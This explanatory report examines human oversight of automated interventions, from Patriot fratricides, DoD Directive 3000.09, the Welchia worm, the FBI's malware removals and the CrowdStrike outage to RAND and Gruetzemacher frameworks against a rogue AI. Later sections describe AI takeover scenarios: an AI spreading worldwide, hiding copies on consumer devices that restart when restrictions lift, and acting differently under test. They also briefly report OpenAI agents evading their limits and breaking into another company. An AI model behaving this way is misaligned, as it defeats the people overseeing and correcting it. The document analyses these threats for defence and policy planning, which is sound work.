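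The officer in the F/A-18 case is a better example. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. He did have some control, since operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. But Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was obviously judging in hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the Army had encouraged them to trust the system. The board's recommendation gave more weight to the officer's few seconds of inaction than to years of decisions by people with much more control over how Patriot worked.

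Blame also went to the operators on the Vincennes, as reflected in the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Blaming them was more justified because the data on their screens was correct. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but his superiors withdrew it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline.

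Elish's argument therefore describes a real danger, but the nearest human doesn't always take the blame. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed bad rules, somebody should answer for those rules, but neither government's published summary names anyone who approved them. This may be a responsibility gap, or the inquiries may not have looked far enough up the chain of command. The armed forces were investigating themselves, and they had reasons to emphasise a range of causes rather than name individuals.

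### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy for weapons such as Patriot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive's earlier version.

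The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, which is close to having a human on the loop.

The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve each response. The exemption covers selecting and engaging equipment, but not people. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests, and their operators need training, displays they can understand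 and a clear way to switch the weapon off. The Pentagon has in effect moved much of the human judgement from the moment of firing to design and testing.

That is sensible when a person could not approve each shot in time. But the limit on targets depends on correct classification, which failed in 2003. A rule that Patriot may fire by itself only at missiles would not have protected the Tornado, because the system had classified the aircraft as a missile. The requirements for testing and training would help more, if the tests included friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment.

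The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, so these rules wouldn't apply to a military countermeasure that disabled an AI system over a network. The Pentagon would need another policy to decide who must approve it.

The 2023 version of the directive replaced one from 2012 without major new limits. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval decisions and a working group to oversee the process. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported that the White House had ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to review and update the directive within 90 days. This is probably the order Weaver (2026) covered on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. If so, the deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether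 the Pentagon has adopted a new version.

Just Security argues that the revision should clarify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. If an officer sends drones after a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the current text doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. It is also unclear how the definitions apply to AI agents that gather intelligence and propose plans to a commander. If the commander approved every strike, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous even if software had chosen the targets and supplied all the evidence for them.

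## Fixes pushed to other people's computers: Welchia, the FBI and CrowdStrike

Unlike an air-defence crew, which operates its own army's equipment, people working in computer security often need to repair a machine that belongs to someone else. The owner may be a small firm that doesn't know about the infection, and the infected machine may already be attacking others. A defender who can reach it over the internet may be able to repair it without asking the owner. An anonymous programmer did this in 2003 with no review, and the FBI has done it since 2021 with a judge's permission. CrowdStrike, the security company that later helped OpenAI with the Hugging Face incident, routinely updates its software on customers' machines, and in 2024 one of these updates crashed millions of those machines.

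### Welchia, August 2003

On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began to spread among Windows computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Blaster used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but many owners had not installed the patch. A week later an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. The author programmed Welchia to delete itself at the start of 2004, or after 120 days if that came sooner.

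Welchia's design suggests good intentions, and the worm did remove Blaster from many machines. But each copy also searched the network for more computers to enter, and this traffic could overload the network. The repair also brought networks down when too many computers tried to fetch the patch at once, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*.

On 19 August Welchia disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems, and passengers in Vancouver queued while staff checked them in by hand. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* also reported trouble on Kentucky state computers that handled food stamps, child support and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reported that many network administrators were still cleaning up after Blaster. In September the US State Department shut down its network for nine hours to deal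 with Welchia.

Accounts of the damage Welchia did to the US Navy's internal network differ. *Navy Marine Corps Internet hit* (Weeks, 2003) quotes a message that described the 100,000-user network as too congested for useful work. In *Virus worms into NMCI* (Nextgov, 2003), officials said the network had not fully crashed and people could still use the programs on their own computers. The true extent is uncertain because the message relied on a news report and the officials had a reason to play the damage down, but both accounts describe serious disruption. *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (Route Fifty, 2003) reports that the contractor running the network began installing an antivirus update within minutes of its release, but many machines were already infected by then.

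Welchia's author may well have tested it, and on a single computer it would have seemed to work, because one machine downloading one patch causes no congestion. The fault appeared only when hundreds of machines downloaded the patch over a shared connection at the same time. A network administrator would probably have spotted this at once, since administrators know how much traffic their connections can carry, and could have installed the patch on a few machines at a time. But no administrator saw the plan, and they could stop the worm only by fighting it on their own networks. Nothing suggests that the author could recall it either. Welchia had an expiry date, but it was up to four months away, too late to help an airline whose passengers were already queuing at the desk.

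One person decided for everybody to release Welchia, and nobody reviewed the plan. This did not create a responsibility gap, because the author knew what the program was for and chose to release it. But nobody knew who the author was, so the people it harmed had no one to ask for an explanation or compensation.

Some security specialists had been debating whether "defensive worms" could be a good idea. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought the Navy's trouble should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea. That seems right for fixes that spread by themselves, and it is a reason for caution about sending one AI to hunt another across the internet. The Navy's trouble is weaker evidence against remote repair in general, because an operator who sends one command to each machine on a list can stop partway through.

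### The Exchange servers, April 2021

In early 2021 several hacking groups used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software companies use to run their own email, to break into computers. They left web shells on many of these computers, small scripts that let an intruder return and control the machine. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March and published patches, but the patches did not remove shells already installed. Owners cleared thousands of computers themselves, though hundreds of shells remained at the end of March. Schneier on Security's *The FBI Is Now Securing Networks Without Their Owners’ Permission* (2021) reported that criminals were now using them too.

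The FBI asked a federal judge in Texas for permission to remove the shells left by one early group. In a sworn statement published with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an agent judged that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the shells themselves, because each shell had its own file name and location or because the owners lacked the technical skill. The FBI planned to connect to each shell, copy it as evidence, and then send a command to delete that one file.

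The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before 2016, a magistrate judge could, with few exceptions, approve searches only within their own district, as the Center for Democracy & Technology explained in *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016). The amended rule lets one judge approve a remote search of computers across the country if someone has damaged them without authorisation and they are in five or more districts. The FBI listed eight districts and argued that the shells had damaged the servers by making them less secure. It also argued that it could "seize" a shell by copying and deleting it.

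Before applying for the warrant, the FBI tested the command on its own server, where it deleted the shell without affecting other files or services. The FBI also evaluated the code and briefed an outside expert. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* described the expert as having validated the method, but the agent told the judge only about a briefing. The expert may have run the code or only heard it described. It is also unclear whether the FBI would have stopped if the expert had objected.

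The FBI asked for 14 days, starting on 9 April, and for permission to delay telling the owners for up to 30 days. It feared that publicity would prompt the hackers to change the shells before it could delete them. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, four days after the requested start date, in *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). The FBI set out to email owners whose addresses were public and to ask internet providers to notify the rest.

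The FBI did not patch the servers or look for anything else the hackers had left, so a server could be hacked again if its owner ignored the notice. Welchia's author had tried to install the patch as well. The FBI's narrower plan left more work undone, but less could go wrong, and the judge could understand all of it from one example of the command.

### PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025

PlugX is a family of malware that lets hackers control a computer and steal its files. The FBI attributes one version to a group that the Chinese government paid. This version spreads on USB sticks and contacts a single internet address for instructions. Researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, took control of that address in September 2023, and hundreds of thousands of other internet addresses contacted it within weeks, according to Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX*. Anyone else who controlled the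 address could have sent commands to the infected computers.

Sekoia then found that it could order the malware to delete itself. Like Welchia's author, it had a fix that it could send to strangers' computers around the world. But its researchers worried about the law and left the decision to each country's computer emergency response team, as The Record reported. Sekoia built a website where participating countries could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports 59,475 deletion commands sent to 5,539 addresses. Asking permission was slow and meant that a machine's repair depended on where it was, but it gave the decision to bodies with some claim to make it.

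In the United States the FBI used Rule 41 again. Working with French police, it waited for an infected computer to contact the server, asked for the computer's address, and sent the deletion command if the computer was in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that this removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over time, so the two figures don't show what share of infections the FBI missed.

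The FBI needed nine warrants, the first issued on 28 August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. Its agent's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* says that the FBI had tested the command and found no effect on legitimate files or functions. It also reports that the FBI had sent the command to thousands of addresses and that the rate of disinfection was steady. Each renewal gave a judge another chance to end the operation after seeing some results, though the FBI had compiled them itself.

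Owners waited much longer to be notified than in 2021. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, again to keep the hackers from learning of the operation and altering the malware. Someone whose computer it cleaned in August may have waited more than four months to find out, and then only through an internet provider. Such removals have become common practice for the FBI, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The FBI has also used the same rule against malware on home and small-office routers.

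### The owners' missing consent

No owner agreed to either removal. Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor and former privacy officer of the National Counterterrorism Center, objected to this after the Exchange operation in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*. He argued that Rule 41 exists to help investigators gather evidence, while the FBI's main purpose was to clean computers, since hundreds of similar shells add little evidence to the first few. He also pointed out that deleting files on other people's computers without permission is normally a crime under the same law the FBI accused the hackers of breaking. That law exempts lawfully authorised police work, but Schwarz thought the exemption could not itself authorise the deletions.

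Schwarz feared that the FBI might one day delete copies of a film from private networks because the film had angered a foreign government. This example is unconvincing, since the part of the rule the FBI used covers computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, and a film doesn't damage computers. His point about purpose is harder to answer, because the rule still doesn't set out when cleaning computers is appropriate. Twenty-two senators had raised the question of cleaning in 2016, before the new rule took effect.

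Supporters stress the urgency. Just Security compared the shells to armed bombs on private land, where the police would enter to defuse them. But it noted that no rule required the government to weigh side effects or arrange outside review before applying for the warrant. The FBI ran its tests voluntarily, and a less careful team could have applied without them. For future cases, Just Security suggested considering factors such as whether the government can identify each infection precisely and remove it without harming anything else. It also said the government should publish whatever standard it adopts.

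Iftimie (2021), a former Justice Department official who later became a lawyer at OpenAI, also defended the operation in *No Server Left Behind*, although he thought it was the first time the department had used criminal law to enter victims' computers on a wide scale to remove malware. He argued mainly that a neutral judge had reviewed the plan, and that many victims were small businesses the FBI could not have reached quickly. He noted that the government had treated owners differently in 2011, when it sent a command to a network of infected computers to stop running malware called Coreflood and gave their owners instructions for opting out.

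Asking the owner first shows respect, but it can also prevent mistakes. A company might have left a shell on its server deliberately to watch the intruder, or might be about to copy the whole server as evidence. The judge could refuse the warrant but knew only what the FBI had written about the servers, and the owners, who knew their servers, learned of the removal afterwards. The Justice Department had also approved the operation, but it was hardly an independent check because it was presenting the operation to the court. The plan was reviewed more than Welchia was, but nobody outside the government both fully understood what it would do on a given server and had the power to stop it.

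### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to let the company change their machines. They install its Falcon software, which watches for and blocks attacks partly from within the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that fails in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection rules, which tell the program what suspicious behaviour looks like, were not released in stages, and customers had no similar control over them. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a new file of rules. More than 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, according to Vumetric's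 *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

The rules covered how Windows programs pass messages to each other. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. This caused no problem as long as every rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last position, because the program then never read the missing item. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

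CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows how the mistake passed one check after another:

| Check | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four earlier releases, March and April | These rules also had a wildcard in the 21st position |
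| Validator, a program that checks each new file | It compared the rule with the written definition, which listed 21 items |
| Customers' own machines | The program did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

These checks were much less independent than one would expect from their number. Most of them never tested a real value in the last position, and the validator accepted the faulty definition. A single test rule with such a value would very likely have crashed a test machine in March. As with Knight Capital's old Power Peg code, the fault lay dormant until an input triggered it, and each successful release made people more confident. CrowdStrike lists trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases among its reasons for going ahead on 19 July.

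CrowdStrike doesn't explain why it had no staged release for rules. It describes them as configuration data rather than code, which may have made them seem less dangerous, and as a way to respond to new threats "at operational speed". The need for speed is a good reason to skip a staged release during an attack, when delay leaves customers exposed. But this update was part of regular operations and was meant to gather information about possible new techniques. CrowdStrike could have waited a day to send it to most customers with very little risk.

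### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing them, and machines that came online later were unaffected. OpenAI's staff took about twice as long to stop a single training run in September 2026.

Withdrawing the faulty file did not help machines that had already crashed. Falcon saves its rules on the computer's disk, and its kernel driver starts early whenever the computer starts, to catch malware that also starts early. A crashed machine could therefore restart, load the same faulty file and crash again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* described more than 8 million machines caught in such loops. If a machine crashed before it could download the corrected file, someone had to repair it another way.

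Recovery took days. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows installations online was back to more than 97% of the level from the week before the update by the evening of 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery.

CrowdStrike then corrected the count, made the program check the length of its list, and began testing every position with a real value. It now sends new rules to a small group of machines first, and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. Customers can choose when and where to receive the rules, though a customer who waits a week also goes without the new protection for that week. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

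### What a warrant, a test and a staged release catch

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A plan with no legal basis, or one that goes further than it needs to | Technical faults, because the judge relies on the operator's account | Four days at most in the Exchange case, after weeks of preparation |
| Test | Faults that appear in the conditions tested | Conditions that nobody thought to include | Perhaps minutes for one missing case, much longer for a realistic network |
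| Staged release | Faults that nobody foresaw, if they appear quickly | Slow damage, and damage that needs many machines at once | The wait after each stage |

Judicial review and testing catch different problems, since a judge would have been unlikely to find CrowdStrike's miscount and testing could not establish whether the FBI was entitled to enter a stranger's server. Getting a warrant can be quick, and in the PlugX case the agent could swear to the application by telephone. Preparation took much longer in the Exchange case, where 38 days passed between Microsoft's disclosure of the flaws and the first day of the warrant. The delay gave owners time to remove thousands of web shells themselves, but it also left the remaining servers open to intruders.

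Staged release is a form of review in which a change goes to a few machines first to test whether it is safe for the rest. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and taken the same 78 minutes to notice the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had been watching that group, it would probably have noticed sooner.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the threat. Let r be the chance that an update crashes machines, N the number of machines, k the cost of each crash, s the share of machines in the first stage, and h the harm per minute from leaving the others without the update. If the first stage always reveals a fault, waiting is worthwhile for up to

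t = r(1 − s)Nk / h minutes.

Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty, a crash costs $100, and 1% of 8.5 million machines get the update first. The expected cost of crashes on the remaining machines is then about $84,000. If the threat does $100 of harm a minute, CrowdStrike could reasonably wait up to 14 hours before updating them. If it does $50,000 a minute, the company should wait less than two minutes. An update is also more likely to be faulty when it does something for the first time, as the rule of 19 July did, so a new kind of rule justifies a longer wait than a routine one.

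The formula does not account for how the hackers might respond. The first stage may reveal the countermeasure to them, and they can then change their malware before the second stage. The FBI gave this reason for keeping both removals secret.

But secrecy makes a staged release less informative. The PlugX removal was in effect staged, because computers received the command only as they contacted the server, and the FBI had to renew its warrant every two weeks. If the command had damaged some of the first computers, the FBI would have had time to stop before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike's stages work because its software reports problems to the company. An owner whose computer failed in September 2024 would not have known that the FBI had sent it a command, and would have had no reason to report the failure to the FBI.

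## RAND's options against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

The FBI tested one short command and obtained a judge's permission before deleting files from thousands of American computers. If an AI system had copied itself onto machines worldwide, a government might have to disable computers in countries it had not consulted, while the AI adapted to each step.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, examines three options the United States might have against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide: exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and sending other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He chose these three because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able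 to carry it out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

Vermeer assumes that somebody has already made the hardest judgement, by establishing that the AI is spreading globally and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. He doesn't say who would decide this or how sure they would have to be.

### Nuclear explosions in space

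One option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to destroy the computers the AI runs on, or enough of them to cripple it. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse would put about 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy the small components connected to it.

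The main uncertainty is whether the pulse would work. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres, the most likely targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer thinks nobody could learn the real effect without setting off such a weapon. Electricity grids are more exposed because their long wires pick up more of the energy. The pulse might therefore cut off the AI's power and leave its computers intact, but everybody else would lose power too.

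Each nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long. The AI could use the gaps to copy itself elsewhere. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might retaliate.

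Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to consent. Advisers could object, but the countries under the explosions could not review the plan unless the United States told them about it. Vermeer thinks the United States would need to communicate with them to some extent to avoid retaliation. That would take time and give them a chance to object, so the United States would lose much of the speed and independence that made the option attractive.

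Nobody could undo the pulse, and people would have to replace the burnt-out equipment without reliable power or telephones. If the AI survived in shielded machines or backups, the pulse would also have destroyed tools people needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and stop existing copies from coordinating, but it would not remove those copies. Vermeer considers attacks on the internet's routing, domain name system and physical connections.

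The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks, which exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and no published list of them exists. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

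Vermeer thinks the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once other machines' copies of their records had expired. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and work without the names, so a shutdown might hinder people more than the AI.

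Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

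Any effective shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, military operations and the control of power and water. The harm would depend on how long the disruption lasted and what still worked without the internet.

Vermeer doesn't identify an official with the authority to order a shutdown. The US government would need many companies to cooperate, or would have to take over their systems. He treats the need for cooperation as an obstacle, but it could also let people outside the government review the decision. The Swedish operator could ask for evidence and refuse to switch off its server. This check would do little good if the operator had only minutes to decide or if the government broke into its systems.

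A shutdown of internet routing or the domain name system is easier to undo than an electromagnetic pulse, because the equipment survives. Repairing cut cables or bombed internet exchanges would take longer than reversing such a shutdown. In either case, engineers would have to coordinate the restart without the internet, and restarting would be safe only if someone had already removed the AI.

### AI sent against AI

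The third option is to send out AI programs that spread from machine to machine as the rogue AI does. In one version, which RAND's Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", the programs would multiply, adapt and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. In the other, a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it from each machine. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown and would do less damage to infrastructure. They don't exist yet, and the main uncertainty is whether they could beat an opponent that also adapts.

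Digital vermin would use up capacity deliberately, as the Welchia worm of 2003 did by accident. Welchia had an expiry date. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. A program that can rewrite itself might also lose its kill switch, so whoever released the vermin could not be sure of stopping them.

The hunter/killer AI would need to break into computers, defeat the rogue AI and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible. If a person had to approve each step, the rogue AI could escape while the hunter/killer AI waited for approval. Without such approval, the people in charge might not notice a mistake until the hunter/killer AI had deleted something vital from thousands of computers.

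A second AI could supervise the hunter and block dangerous actions, but Vermeer warns that these restrictions might make the hunter too weak. The supervisor would probably need to be about as capable as the hunter to understand its tactics quickly enough to veto them, and people would then have the same problem supervising the supervisor.

A government could assign whole data centres to the hunter, while a rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if more computing power does make an AI more capable. People could also cut the power to those data centres, which would give them some control without having to follow the hunter's every step. Somebody outside the team that built the hunter should be able to do this. Copies that the hunter had left on other people's machines might keep running,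 however, so reviewers would need to approve limits on what it could enter and delete before anyone released it.

Vermeer suggests trying AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. These measures could interfere with each other. A shutdown would cut off an AI sent to hunt the rogue one from its supervisors and from machines it had not yet reached, and a pulse might destroy the data centres it ran on. Someone who understood all three measures would therefore have to plan them together before a crisis. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably, and recommends coordinating with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such a crisis.

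### The simulated National Security Council

Planning would also depend on knowing what had happened, and a series of RAND exercises suggests that finding that out might be the first obstacle. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer also co-wrote, describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

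In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

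The players' plans depended on whom they blamed:

- They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If the committee wrongly blamed China, the United States could lose a partner it needed and perhaps start a war, while the AI continued to spread.

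The dozen advisers all relied on the same briefing, so they provided less of a check than their number suggests. They were in much the same position as the admiral whom the Vincennes's crew told about an approaching F-14. A second team that examined the attack separately would be a better check, and the players asked for a faster way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks. Smith and colleagues report that not knowing whether more attacks were coming inclined the players towards more aggressive responses.

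RAND found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are good candidates for advance approval, or even automation, because they don't depend on identifying the attacker. Isolating a data centre still harms the people who rely on it, so reviewers would need to know beforehand who those people are.

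The players lacked basic information for anything broader, such as which systems were most vulnerable and whether the government could shut down some machines without shutting down all of them. Private companies own many of these systems, and some come from abroad. The players wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. In one session, they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate a response.

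Participants in two sessions discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. If thousands of people followed advice to destroy machines, each would be acting on a plan nobody had reviewed.

Four short sessions can show what experienced people worry about, but not which response would work. The scenario's assumption that the culprit would be identified after a week was also optimistic. OpenAI did not link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until nine days after the intrusion began, and investigators might need much longer if a rogue AI had no developer to search its records.

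### Detecting a crisis and deciding how serious it is

RAND's July 2025 preparedness report gives several reasons why a warning might come late. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with few outside checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can modify and run it without monitoring.

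The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also asks governments to consider mandatory reporting, track computing resources and protect employees who disclose risks. Reporting rules would have to cover early, ambiguous signs to be useful. For example, the OpenAI team that saw agents leaving messages on a package server in May 2026 might not have considered this a loss of control.

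The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale of warning levels for such signs. Level 3 means several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that an AI is strategically hiding what it does. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways of containing the AI remain. A government's strongest measures would probably come too late at level 5, so it would need to decide whether to use them at level 3 or 4, when the evidence was weaker.

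Participants in other RAND exercises also wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. They considered whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more broadly, possibly even with adversaries. Sharing it broadly would give more people a chance to spot a mistaken diagnosis, but might also reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit.

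*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a way to match the response to the incident. Ross Gruetzemacher, who had peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no AI is trying to escape control. For example, several AI systems might react to each other faster than people can follow, and separating them should stop the trouble. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, like those that halt stock markets, because people can reset them quickly.

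In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to what people do. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps, each authorised at a higher level than the last. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He sorts the measures for both kinds of incident into three classes by severity:

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: authorised escalation |
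|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation of programs, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
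| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Shutdown of power and production, at catastrophic cost |

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident's damage is on the scale of the damage those measures would cause. This would prevent a government from blacking out a country over a minor incident. Read literally, though, the rule would mean waiting for the damage to happen. For a threat that grows quickly, officials would need to compare the damage the measures would cause with the damage they expected from the threat.

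The framework also requires somebody to tell an accident from an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how. OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would have been hard to classify. Nobody planned their cooperation, which suggests an accident, but they worked around the limits on them and broke into another company. OpenAI in effect treated the July server outage as an accident when it restarted its experiments after a repair, and agents soon got back onto the internet. When the type of incident is unclear, it seems safer to stop the system quickly, as in an accident, but to restart it only after the checks for an adversary.

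Those checks could be very difficult. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides copies of itself across consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports show that governments are lifting their restrictions. He would use a hunter/killer AI mainly at this stage, after containment, because the hunter can't immediately cut off the power and networks that the rogue AI needs. Waiting until then would also give people more time to supervise the hunter.

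Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker is compromised. This is sensible for a data centre running experiments, because the people who run it can usually wait, but on a power grid it would let anybody who can tamper with the breaker cause a blackout. He also proposes requiring two people to identify themselves in person to restart large power systems. A two-person rule for the shutdown would be at least as valuable, since mistakenly cutting off a region's power could kill people before anyone restored it.

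### When the people in charge can't be reached

Gruetzemacher would reserve a Class 2 shutdown for cases in which humans were about to lose power over their own future. It would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so it should require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He warns that automatic circuit breakers generally don't suit Class 2, because a false positive would be so harmful.

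A footnote, however, says that strong evidence may be hard to get quickly. It adds that protocols for "defaulting to this without receipt of other directives" may be needed if it is impossible to coordinate with the people in charge of infrastructure controls. Gruetzemacher also allows that automatic breakers with extreme thresholds might be useful if an AI had already damaged people's ability to respond.

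He makes the suggestion tentatively and doesn't say who would start the shutdown or how long they would wait. There is a reasonable argument for a rule of this kind, because an AI could defeat a plan that can't proceed without a few officials by cutting their communications. A known default would remove that advantage and might deter an AI from trying.

But the people in charge could fall silent for reasons other than an AI takeover, such as a storm, a faulty software update or the response itself. Class 1 measures include shutting down networks, which could stop instructions from reaching staff at a power station. A default that treated this silence as a reason for Class 2 measures would then escalate a serious but limited response into a catastrophic one, even though nobody had learned anything new about the AI.

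A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence would need to be. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, e the share of its harm that the shutdown would prevent, D the harm if nobody acted, and K the harm from the shutdown. Acting by default is worthwhile only if

p·e·D > K.

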